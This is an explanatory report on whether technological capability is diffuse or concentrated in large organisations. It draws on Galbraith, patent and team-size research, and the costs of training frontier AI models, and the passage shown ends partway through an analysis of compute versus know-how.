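# Whether technological capability is diffuse or concentrated in large, capital-intensive organisations

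## Two accounts of where technology comes from

Economists and historians have long disagreed about whether technological capability is diffuse, so that individuals and small groups can produce advanced technology, or concentrated in large organisations with a great deal of capital. In the twentieth century they argued about cars, chemicals and weapons. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because a few very large companies build the most capable AI systems, while anyone with a suitable computer can download and run many others. The answer matters for competition policy, military planning and any attempt to control a dangerous technology, since a government can supervise a few companies much more easily than millions of people.

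### The inventor and the laboratory

The popular account credits new technology to individuals. In the nineteenth-century version, an inventor works alone in a shed until the device runs. In the Silicon Valley version, two friends start a computer company in a garage, and in films a solitary hacker defeats a bank or an army from a bedroom. The idea that somebody might build advanced AI in a basement is another version of the same account. These stories imply that talent and good ideas are scarce, that a private person can afford the equipment, and that money and organisation come in later, to sell a working invention in quantity. If that is right, capability is spread about as widely as talent, and nobody can predict from budgets where the next important technology will appear.

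The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter took a position close to this one in 1911 and close to its opposite in 1942. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), he described growth as the work of entrepreneurs. *Entrepreneurship, New Combinations of Resources, and the Profit-and-Loss System* (2022), a chapter in an introduction to his work from the Fraser Institute, a think tank, opens with his definition of "enterprise" as the carrying out of new combinations and of entrepreneurs as the individuals who carry them out. A new combination could be a new product or a new way of making an old one. Schumpeter thought it usually came from a new firm, because the owners of stage coaches are not, in general, the people who build railways. Unlike the inventor in the shed, his entrepreneur need not have invented anything. He does need command over materials and labour, which he gets mainly by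 borrowing. Even in the 1911 version, then, success depends on capital, though the capital belongs to somebody else.

By 1942, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, Schumpeter had made the large firm central to his account, in which teams of trained specialists in company laboratories now routinely produced improvements. The economist Lazonick compares the two books and quotes the later one, which calls the large enterprise "the most powerful engine" of economic progress, partly because of business practices that look restrictive in a single case. Scholars have read the relation between the books in contradictory ways. Langlois (2002), in *Schumpeter and the Obsolescence of the Entrepreneur*, describes a "standard interpretation" of Schumpeter's claim that progress would eventually become "mechanized", and calls that interpretation the conventional wisdom. For this report, it matters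 more that the same careful observer could find good grounds for either view, depending on which industries and decades he studied.

### Galbraith's argument

John Kenneth Galbraith, a Harvard economist who had run American price controls during the Second World War, gave a fuller explanation of why size should matter. In *The New Industrial State*, Galbraith (1967) began by defining technology as "the systematic application of scientific or other organized knowledge to practical tasks". He was impatient with the popular picture of the American economy, noting that the US Department of Commerce had tried to explain it in 1965 by describing a lemonade stand run by two children.

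The argument is that nobody can apply organised knowledge to a car as a whole. A metallurgist has no special knowledge of cars as such, but can work on the engine block; a mechanical engineer can work on the machining of the crankshaft, and a chemist on the paint. So a firm that wants to use science must divide the job until each piece falls within an established field. In practice the division goes further, and the metallurgist ends up working on one special steel for one function.

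Most of what Galbraith says about modern industry follows from this division. The firm needs specialists, because only they have the knowledge. It also needs an organisation to combine their work, which is hard enough that it hires specialists in organising too. Work on the smallest pieces has to start long before final assembly, so production takes longer from start to finish. The firm also needs more capital to pay for unfinished goods, expertise and machines that perform a single function. These machines are nearly useless if the design changes, so the firm has to commit its money to one version of one product years before any sale. It therefore has to plan by forecasting what customers will want, securing its supplies in advance and, Galbraith added, doing what it can to ensure that customers want the product when it arrives.

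He illustrates this with the Ford Motor Company at two dates. The company formed on June 16, 1903, and put its first car on the market that October. It had an authorised capital of $150,000 but issued only $100,000 of stock, $28,000 of it for cash, and employed an average of 125 men that year. A WDI Publishing account of the company's early years adds that twelve investors put up the $28,000, and that at most of the hundreds of American car firms of the period, teams of two or three men assembled each car from standard parts. Ford could get steel from a warehouse in the morning and shape it that afternoon. The Dodge brothers, whose machine shop made the engine and chassis, could have switched from gasoline to steam power in a few hours. When a Los Angeles dealer complained that the front wheels turned the wrong way, the company fixed the fault promptly and its reputation survived.

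Ford brought out the Mustang in the spring of 1964, after three and a half years of preparation. For about the last eighteen months, it was fairly firmly committed to one design. Engineering and styling cost $9 million and tooling another $50 million. The company employed 317,000 people and had assets of about $6 billion. The tools and steel for the Mustang could be used only for that car. In a later edition Galbraith extended the comparison to 1977, when Ford spent roughly $600 million on two new models, though he conceded that part of the increase was inflation.

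Ford made vastly more cars in 1964 than in 1903, and volume alone would explain a large part of the growth in staff and assets. Galbraith wrote that capital had increased by more than the greater output required, but he gave no figure for the excess. He also pointed out that the $28,000 leaves out the plant and machinery of suppliers like the Dodge brothers. The design cost and the preparation time are better evidence for his case than the head count, because a firm has to pay for a design whether it sells a thousand cars or a million. But the Mustang was hardly an invention, so the comparison shows what it takes to make a refined product in quantity rather than who comes up with new ideas.

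Galbraith extended the same reasoning from the firm to the state. At the end of March 1587, Philip II of Spain decided to invade England, though he had no navy. He assembled one largely from merchant ships, and 130 vessels sailed in May 1588. Galbraith estimated that a leading industrial power would need at least twenty years to build a modern fleet of the same number, with nuclear submarines and carriers. No company can take on such a risk alone, so the government pays for the development or guarantees to buy the result.

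The Marxist political scientist Miliband (1968), in *Professor Galbraith and American Capitalism*, accepted Galbraith's view that a few hundred corporations were at the centre of the American economy. He quoted Galbraith's figure that four of them accounted for about 22 percent of industrial research spending in 1960. But he rejected the claim that power inside these firms had passed from owners and managers to specialists. The economist Kling (1998), in *The New Industrial State and the Rise of the Dilbert Sector*, called Galbraith "little more than an intellectual curiosity", but kept his link between technology and bureaucracy. Kling argued that banks and insurers had added so many layers of management because they had to build large computer systems, and expected the number of layers to fall once software became cheaper and easier to change. The reviewer advaitcore, in *This is not the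 age of the small man*, argues that Galbraith's theory stopped holding in the 1980s, when high interest rates and corporate raiders forced big industrial firms to behave more like small owner-run ones.

Galbraith himself admitted in 1985 that he had underrated foreign competition and the tendency of old organisations to become mediocre. This concession is serious, because a mediocre large firm may lose to a newcomer whatever its budget. Still, most of these objections concern which large firms prosper and who controls them. Only Kling's addresses the central claim that complex products need many specialists and a costly organisation to coordinate their work. He argues that a change in the technology could weaken that need.

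Defenders of the popular account usually respond by citing a famous founder. James K. Galbraith, also an economist, discussed Bill Gates in his foreword to the 2007 edition of his father's book. He wrote that Microsoft initially depended on an exclusive arrangement with IBM, that large committees produced its software, and that the image of the young genius served as marketing. He thought Robert Noyce, the physicist who co-founded the chip maker Intel, was a better example of a scientist-entrepreneur, but added that Intel's technical lead had come to depend on large scientific teams. Both cases are consistent with a middle position, in which a few people can start something that only a large organisation can sustain.

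### Mumford and the politics of scale

Galbraith argued that the "imperatives of technology and organization", rather than ideology, determine the shape of economic society (quoted in a review in The New York Review of Books). He saw the American corporation and the Soviet planning ministry as responses to the same need. Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic, disagreed. His essay *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) argued that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the first kingdoms of the Near East. Authoritarian technics depend on central command over large masses of people and resources, and are immensely powerful but unstable. Democratic technics are small in scale and directed by the craftsman or farmer who uses them, which makes them weak but durable. Mumford thought a society could choose the balance between the two, but that one choosing only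 on grounds of output would end up with the authoritarian kind.

### Five acts

Much of the argument between these writers comes from treating "having a technology" as a single thing. Technological capability means being able to produce a technical result reliably, which takes more than knowing in principle how it is done. Very few organisations can make a jet engine that runs for thousands of hours, though many physicists could explain how one works. There are five ways to take part in a capability, and they differ greatly in cost. Building it first means achieving a result nobody has achieved before. Building it later means achieving that result through one's own work after somebody else has shown it is possible. Copying it means duplicating the finished thing without repeating the work that led to it. Running it means operating it, and putting it to use means getting a practical job done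 with it.

Developing, copying, producing and using a technology can require very different capabilities, as a medicine in tablet form shows. The company that develops it first may spend a decade looking for a molecule that works and testing it on thousands of patients, and most such searches fail. A rival that later develops its own molecule aimed at the same mechanism in the body still needs chemists and clinical trials, but it knows that the approach can succeed. Copying is much cheaper. When the patent expires, a generic manufacturer can look up the structure of the molecule and start production without repeating the search. Producing the tablets batch after batch takes a factory, but an ordinary one. Using the medicine takes only a doctor and a patient. The capability to develop such medicines is therefore concentrated in a few dozen companies, while the capability to use them is spread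 over most of the world. This pattern varies between technologies. Insulin, for example, is much harder to copy than a simple tablet because manufacturers grow it in living cells.

Online commerce has a similar split. Open Oregon's textbook chapter *The Imperatives of Technology* observes that Amazon, Airbnb and Uber have increased the number of small merchants, hosts and drivers, while a handful of corporations control the markets in which they trade. The garage stories also fit this pattern, because the founders of a garage computer company built a new product using chips they bought from a manufacturer with a factory.

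### The terms for AI

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function. A computer turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers, called weights, by multiplying and adding, and produces probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. They also use "compute" loosely to mean the chips that do the arithmetic.

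Training produces the model. The developer starts with random weights, runs text through the model, measures how far the model's predictions are from the words that follow, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After repeating this over a vast amount of text, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers or on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Inference is running the finished model to reply to requests, without changing its weights. Each reply takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but the total grows with the number of replies.

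After training, a model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. Some developers keep the file on their own machines and sell access over the internet, while others publish it. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps the training data and methods private. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date. Because the frontier moves, a group that only now matches last year's best model may be far behind the current frontier.

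In terms of the five acts, training a model from scratch is building, whether it is done first or later. Copying can be as simple as obtaining the weights. Running the model is inference, and putting it to use covers everything people do with the answers, from drafting letters to designing experiments.

Training is also a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. If training costs F, each answer costs c to produce, and the developer sells N answers, the average cost of an answer is F/N + c. Suppose, with invented figures, that training costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent. A developer that sells 100 million answers must recover $1.01 on each, while one that sells 100 billion must recover only 1.1 cents. Developers with many customers therefore have an advantage, much as Ford did from long production runs in 1964. Someone who downloads open weights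 pays only c, which includes the cost of the hardware.

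## What the record of invention shows

An improvement to a product or a factory is a fixed cost, like training an AI model, so a firm with larger sales can justify spending more on it. Economists call this cost spreading, and it is one general reason to expect invention to move into larger organisations. Another is that each person can learn only so much. Patent records and the careers of individual inventors give some support to both reasons, but they also show that people without the backing of a large firm kept inventing for much longer than Schumpeter expected.

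### Cost spreading

If an improvement saves a firm *s* dollars per unit and the firm expects to sell *Q* units, the improvement is worth *s × Q* to the firm, and it gains from the research if the research costs less than that. *Big firms have different incentives*, by Clancy and Dyèvre, gives the example of a process that saves $1 per car. A firm that expects to sell ten thousand cars should pay at most $10,000 to invent it, while a firm that expects to sell a million should pay up to $1 million.

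The same relation explains why large firms can look bad at research. Suppose engineers could find three separate ways to save $1 per car, at research costs of $5,000, $200,000 and $800,000. The small firm pays only for the first. The large firm pays for all three, spending $1,005,000 to save $3 million. It spends $335,000 for each dollar it takes off the cost of a car, compared with $5,000 at the small firm, but all three projects make money. Economists had long known that larger firms in an industry do more research and development (R&D) but get less from each dollar, and many concluded that size was no advantage. *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) showed that a simple model of cost spreading produces both patterns and implies that size does help.

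The advantage depends on how hard it is to sell the idea by itself. If a small workshop could license its $1 saving to the large carmaker, it could collect on a million cars without making any. In a second paper, *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries* (1996), Cohen and Klepper suggested that new processes are harder to sell than new products, so the return on process research depends more on the firm's own output. Two findings fit this explanation. Clancy and Dyèvre report that American public companies with more process patents than product patents tended to be larger between 1976 and 2020. In a 1994 survey of manufacturing laboratories, 35 percent of respondents considered patents effective for protecting new products, but only 23 percent considered them effective for new processes.

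Large firms also have a reason to avoid some inventions. A firm that already sells a product will lose some of those sales if it invents a better one, while a newcomer has no existing sales to lose. Economists call this the replacement effect. Clancy and Dyèvre describe a study by Akcigit and Goldschlag that compared inventors of similar age, income and patenting history who moved either to firms at most five years old or to firms more than 21 years old with over 1,000 employees. Those who joined the older firms went on to file about 6 percent fewer patent applications than those who joined the young firms, and earned about 13 percent more. They may have been working on process improvements that nobody patents, or on projects that did not threaten existing products. The two groups may also have differed in ways that the records do not show.

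Firm size is also a poor predictor of R&D intensity, which is R&D spending relative to sales. In *Firm Size and R&D Intensity*, Cohen, Levin and Mowery (1987) found that the size of the firm and of the business unit together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in R&D intensity, while industry explained nearly half. This is compatible with cost spreading, because a firm with ten times another's sales and ten times its research budget has the same R&D intensity.

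### The burden of knowledge

Galbraith thought that the division of knowledge forced firms to hire many specialists. The economist Benjamin Jones made a similar idea testable. Jones (2008), *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts from the fact that each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered. As the stock of knowledge grows, people must either study for longer or master a narrower part of it. Those who specialise more narrowly will more often need colleagues.

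In Jones's model, an inventor who masters a share *b* of the knowledge in a field of depth *D* must learn an amount *b × D*. If people can learn only a fixed amount *K* before they start work, each covers a share *K/D*, and it takes *D/K* people to cover the whole field. When the depth doubles, so does the number of people. The full model lets inventors choose how much to learn and which field to enter, so the number of people is not strictly proportional to depth.

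Jones studied 2.9 million American patents granted from 1963 to 1999. The records name the inventors on the 2.1 million granted from 1975, and he found birth dates for about 55,000 of these inventors in public records. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999, with increases in all 36 technological categories. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. The age trend is the least secure of the three findings because the inventors whose ages he found are not a random sample.

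Jones then compared fields at the same date. To estimate how much knowledge lay behind a patent, he counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents that built on more earlier patents had larger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet inventors in almost every field obtained their first patent at about 29. Jones's explanation is that few people would enter a field that required many more years of study for the same income, so inventors in fields with more to learn specialise more instead.

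His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked out the design with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and he was possibly the only person in the world who did.

Teams have grown outside industry too. Across 19.9 million research papers, the average number of authors in science and engineering rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. In mathematics, which needs little equipment, the share of papers with more than one author grew from 19 to 57 percent. Expensive laboratories cannot explain the growth in mathematics. Specialisation is a more plausible explanation, although cheaper communication and changing norms about who counts as an author probably contributed.

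These numbers are evidence against the solitary genius, but they give much less support to Galbraith's case for the large corporation, because a team of two or three is still small. Patents leave out the technicians, managers and suppliers who helped, so the true number of people behind an invention may be many times higher. Even so, the burden of knowledge explains why Hoff needed Faggin, but not why either would need a firm with thousands of employees. The explanation for that lies in what happens after the invention.

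### Invention and development

Inventing means coming up with a new device or process and showing that it can work. Development means making it work reliably at an acceptable price, which usually requires long testing and repeated redesign. In the terms of the five acts, a group has built a capability first only when it has done both.

Development costs much more than research. In the "Invention" chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton says he thinks "development and research" would be a more accurate phrase than "research and development". The DC-3 airliner cost about $300,000 to develop in the 1930s, and the DC-8 cost $112 million in the 1950s. Production can cost even more. The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War cost $2 billion, of which research and development took $70 million, or 3.5 percent. Most of the rest paid for two nuclear factories,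 at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

If invention costs less than development, individuals should have kept inventing long after large firms took over development. John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman found many who did in case histories of modern inventions. Hintz's *Independent Inventors in an Era of Burgeoning R&D* reports that individuals received more American patents than corporations did until the early 1930s, and still received nearly half of them through the 1950s. By then General Electric had been running its research laboratory for half a century. Samuel Ruben, one of the inventors Hintz describes, licensed his patents to manufacturers and worked as their consultant. His main licensee, the P.R. Mallory Company, bought ideas from outsiders like him while also building its own laboratories.

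Ruben belonged to an old profession. *The Decline of the Independent Inventor* (Lamoreaux and Sokoloff, 2005) describes a busy nineteenth-century trade in patents. From 1836 the American patent office examined each application for originality, so buyers could be fairly confident of what they were getting, and specialised agents brought inventors and manufacturers together. Inventors could then leave production to somebody else. Licensing gets around large firms' advantage in cost spreading, because an inventor who owns no factory can share in the sales of a firm that owns one.

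To see how the profession changed, Lamoreaux and Sokoloff sampled about 6,600 patents from 1870–71, 1890–91 and 1910–11. They traced every inventor in the samples whose surname began with B for 25 years before and after, which gave them 561 people and 6,057 patents. They also studied "great inventors", meaning those born between 1820 and 1885 who had an entry in the *Dictionary of American Biography*. Among the B inventors who lived in the United States, about 31 percent received ten or more patents and accounted for about 81 percent of the group's patents. Many of them sold patents to several buyers.

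By the early twentieth century this independence was shrinking. The share of B inventors who sold their patents to four or more buyers rose from 7.5 percent in the first sample to 12.5 percent in the second, then fell to 9.4 percent in the third. Schooling also mattered more. Among great inventors born between 1820 and 1845, those with college or graduate training in a technical field received only 10 percent of the patents. Among those born between 1865 and 1885, the share was about 60 percent.

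The prolific inventors of the 1870–71 sample had spread their patents fairly evenly over their working lives, but those of 1910–11 obtained only about 15 percent of theirs in the first five years and nearly 60 percent after the fifteenth year. The later group assigned almost none of their early patents to companies that bore their own names, but about a third of those from late in their careers. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff infer that invention had come to need more capital than friends and local partners could supply, and that investors wanted to see a record of success first. This is plausible, though they had no direct figures for what inventors spent. Older inventors also have more experience and know more manufacturers, which could explain some of the pattern.

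Inventors could fund their work without taking a job in a corporate laboratory. In the states around New York, the 1910–11 inventors assigned 22.1 percent of their patents to large companies and 2.7 percent to companies that bore their own names. In the group of Midwestern states that included Ohio, the figures were 4.1 and 31.4 percent. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff suggest that local investors in cities such as Cleveland may account for the difference. They conclude that Schumpeter was right about the rising cost of invention but too pessimistic about the entrepreneur. Inventors working alone had become rarer, but many later inventors owned part of a company rather than working for one like General Electric.

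The history of the first corporate laboratories supports this reading. Edgerton points out that the firms that founded them were already large and often reacting to outsiders. Eastman Kodak feared the Lumière brothers' colour photographs, General Electric feared a lamp invented by the chemist Walter Nernst, and AT&T feared that radio, developed by Guglielmo Marconi and others, would undercut the telephone. All three firms then stayed dominant for decades, partly through research. At least 15 of the 23 companies that spent the most on R&D in 1997 had existed before 1914.

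### Are small teams more original?

A count of patents gives a better paper clip the same weight as the transistor, so individuals could hold half of all patents and still produce few of the important ones. Citations are one measure of importance. In the 1950s, a scientist writing alone was more likely than a team to produce an exceptionally cited paper. By about 2000, a team's paper in science or engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo author's to reach a thousand citations. Individual inventors were no more likely than teams to produce exceptionally cited patents, even in 1975, when the records begin.

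But a paper can collect thousands of citations for improving on an established idea. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, wanted to separate work that extends earlier ideas from work that replaces them. They used a measure called the disruption index. For a given paper, let *A* be the number of later papers that cite it and none of its references, *B* the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *C* the number that cite its references but ignore the paper itself. The index is

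D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

and runs from −1 to +1. If 60 later papers cite it alone, 20 cite it with its references and 20 cite only the references, the index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. The idea is that researchers stop citing the older work once a new paper has made it unnecessary.

Wu and colleagues applied the index to more than 50 million teams, and the version published in 2019 covered 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. Small teams tended to disrupt existing work and large teams to develop it. According to the summary in *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), teams of three or fewer also drew more on older and less popular ideas, and large teams often took up what small ones had started. These findings would fit the division between invention and development well.

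Huang and Xie (2026) dispute this result in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, arguing that it comes mostly from the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer list makes it more likely that a later author will happen to cite something on it. In the example above, suppose a longer list moves ten papers from *A* to *B* and raises *C* from 20 to 40. The index falls from 0.4 to about 0.17, although no one's opinion of the paper has changed. Using 47 million papers, Huang and Xie deleted references at random until teams of every size had lists of similar length. Disruption then rose with team size. It also rose with team size on a new measure, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores.

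In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply that the new measure makes nearly everything look disruptive. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself cannot produce a negative score, and most reference lists contain many rarely cited works, which raise the average. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the original index, and 106 of those have positive scores on the new measure. One of the 106 is a 1995 paper that repeated in sodium what another group had just achieved in rubidium, which seems much closer to development than disruption. In a sample of 9.4 million articles, Lin and colleagues also found that papers by several authors were still more likely than single-author papers with the same number of references to rank among the 5 percent that most strongly developed earlier work.

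Huang and Xie give good reason to distrust simple comparisons on the old index, but there is also good reason, from Lin and colleagues, to distrust its replacement. The last result of Lin and colleagues supports only half of the original claim, because large teams could do more development without small teams doing more disruption. Huang and Xie studied only papers, so their recalculation does not affect the claim about patents. The effect may also be too small to matter much. Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts in scholarly citation practice*, found that disruption rose slightly with team size after adjusting for other factors. The difference between teams of two and teams of 25 was 0.09 of a standard deviation, which they judged to be at the level of noise.

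Small teams can also rely on expensive equipment. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* notes that small groups of astronomers depend on access to observing time. Three people can publish a surprising result using a telescope that only a large institution could build, so judging by the author list alone would make the capability look far more diffuse than it is.

### What patents and citations leave out

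Most patents are worthless, and Edgerton notes that owners keep at most a tenth of them in force for the full term. Patent habits also differ so much between countries that patent counts would make Japan three times as inventive as the United States at the end of the twentieth century, a conclusion Edgerton doubts. American residents received between 30,000 and 50,000 patents a year from 1910 to 1990, while spending on R&D grew enormously. That might mean inventions became more expensive, or only that patents are a bad way to count them.

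The gaps in the record favour different accounts of technology. Patents understate what large manufacturers do, because firms keep many process improvements secret, but they also miss people who never apply. Edgerton mentions the millions of untrained architects and builders who have put up the poor districts of the world's largest cities, and he thinks most invention has taken place where people use technology, often under the users' control. Patent citations have a further problem, since examiners rather than inventors add most of them. None of these records shows what the work cost or whether anyone could have repeated it.

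Edgerton's larger complaint is that people confuse technology with invention. Historians write about what was new at a given date, and mainly about the new things that later succeeded, so they neglect failed inventions and the older technologies that most people were using. Case histories of famous inventors are especially prone to this bias. They can show that individuals sometimes succeed, but not how often, because they leave out the people who failed. They also provide little evidence about who could make or operate the inventions once they existed.

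### Differences between industries

The pharmaceutical industry comes closest to Galbraith's picture. A survey of twelve American-owned companies, *R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1995), found that larger companies had lower costs per newly approved drug. *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* (1996) attributes part of the advantage of large drug research programmes to sharing fixed costs, and part to using knowledge from one programme in another. Clinical testing has become so expensive that, on Edgerton's figures, industry spending on R&D grew nearly twentyfold between the 1960s and the 1990s while the number of new drugs approved each year only doubled. New biotechnology firms entered the industry in the 1970s and 1980s, but in 2004 the largest of them, Amgen, had about a fifth of the sales of each of the leading drug companies.

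In semiconductors, the advantage passed from a large organisation to smaller firms. The transistor came from Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T's telephone monopoly, in 1947. Employees then left for younger and smaller firms, which Edgerton credits with much of the progress from the 1950s to the 1970s. Fairchild Semiconductor, founded in 1957, introduced the key process for making integrated circuits, and Intel brought out the microprocessor in 1971, when it was three years old. Intel has since become one of the world's largest spenders on R&D. Cars followed a similar path much earlier. The Model T came from a small firm in 1908, and by the end of the century a new design cost between £100 million and £500 million.

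Software is the usual example of invention by small organisations, because a programmer needs little equipment and can copy the finished product for almost nothing. *Does radical innovation best get done by big firms or little ones?*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, accepts that small newcomers created the spreadsheet and the internet search engine but warns against generalising from them. Both ran on computers and networks that large, capital-intensive firms had developed, and new medicines or energy technologies still need long and expensive programmes. The blog lists antibiotics among the inventions of large corporations, whereas Edgerton traces penicillin to a London medical school and the University of Oxford. A university group with modest means could discover what the drug did, but producing it for an army took a large wartime programme.

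## What it takes to build a frontier AI model

Developing a frontier AI model takes chips, electricity, data, experiments and staff, and costs billions of dollars a year at the leading companies. More than half of the money goes on computing.

### Chips, power, data and staff

Developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which perform many multiplications at once. The Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. Analysts use it as a unit, so "a million H100-equivalents" means any set of chips with the combined peak speed of a million H100s.

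OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rent most of their chips. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before offering shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Such costs include fees to cloud providers, rent for data-centre capacity, equipment leases and energy, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*. Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so compute made up a little over half of its operating costs of about $17 billion.

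Electricity is part of the compute bill, so its cost can only be estimated roughly. OpenAI had data centres with a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, compares this with the demand of 1.5 million American homes. Running at that level for a year would take about 16.6 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $1.2 billion at an assumed 7 cents each. Press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute in 2025 at $16 billion. Electricity is therefore a small part of the cost, even if a site with enough of it is hard to find.

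Data is the hardest input to price. Developers take much of their text from the public web and license or commission more, but they seldom publish what they pay. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites, but that was a legal settlement and gives little indication of the market price. Developers also use existing models to write training text, and the cost of this synthetic data is counted as compute spending.

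Staff costs are also partly hidden. Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and fees to partners in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that and the compute bill from its $17 billion leaves roughly $5 billion for researchers, other employees and everything else. For 2025, the accounts imply total operating costs of about $12.7 billion. Epoch AI put Anthropic's research compute that year at $4.1 billion and its inference at $2.7 billion, which would leave about $5.9 billion for everything else. Both remainders are upper limits on staff costs, but even a tenth of either would be far more than a small group could afford.

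### The final training run and the research before it

The final training run produces the model that a company releases. People who quote the cost of a model usually mean this run alone. Before it starts, researchers generate synthetic data, train smaller models to compare ideas, and train other models that are never released.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went on the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. To price their final runs, Denain and Wu used the formula

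cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chips run below their peak speed in practice because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. The fraction of peak speed they reach is called utilisation. At 25 percent utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips as fast as the H100 needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 an hour.

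Final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The MiniMax share falls to about 12 percent without one family of video models, and Denain and Wu could give only a wide range for the largest of those models. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

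This split affects the cost of building a capability later. A company that follows others can see which ideas worked and skip some experiments, so its final runs should take a larger share of its research compute. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

The compute used in a final training run can also fall while research compute grows. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

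Research takes most of the compute at Anthropic as well. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion spent on compute in the first half of 2026, while serving paying customers took $2.38 billion. Most of the compute bill was therefore close to a fixed cost.

### The $5.6 million model

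The best-known low figure for training cost is for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.788 million chip-hours on the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many commentators took this as the price of catching up with American companies.

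According to the technical report, the sum covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of running the model for users. Because the sum is based on the price of renting chips, it doesn't show how much capital was needed to buy the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for about 57 days.

If DeepSeek's final training run took the same share of its research compute as OpenAI's or MiniMax's did, its research compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This range is only illustrative, because DeepSeek has not published the actual share and its experiments may have served several models.

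The $5.6 million is believable, though, as the price of one run. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the chips could do that in the reported time running at a third of the H100's peak speed quoted above. So a team that already knows what to do, and has the data and code ready, can train a strong model for a few million dollars, but most of the money goes on getting to that point.

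### Compute or know-how

If developers spend most of their compute on finding out what works, a company with better ideas might need much less. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from better methods, including methods that only one company has.

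The study covered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. The study measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and adjusted the scores so that guessing earns zero. It estimated training compute as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens, because each weight takes part in about six operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to correct the weights.

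They then fitted this equation, in which *y* is the adjusted score as a fraction:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures shared progress from methods that spread through the whole field over time. The developer term measures a company's lasting advantage over small developers, which may come from secret techniques but also from better data or the use of a larger model as a teacher. The remainder is what the other terms do not explain about a particular model.

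The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. A model that scores 50 percent has odds of 1 to 1, so its log-odds are zero. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and raises the score to 69 percent. Another tenfold increase raises it to 83 percent. Each tenfold increase adds the same amount to the log-odds but fewer points to the score as the score approaches 100 percent.

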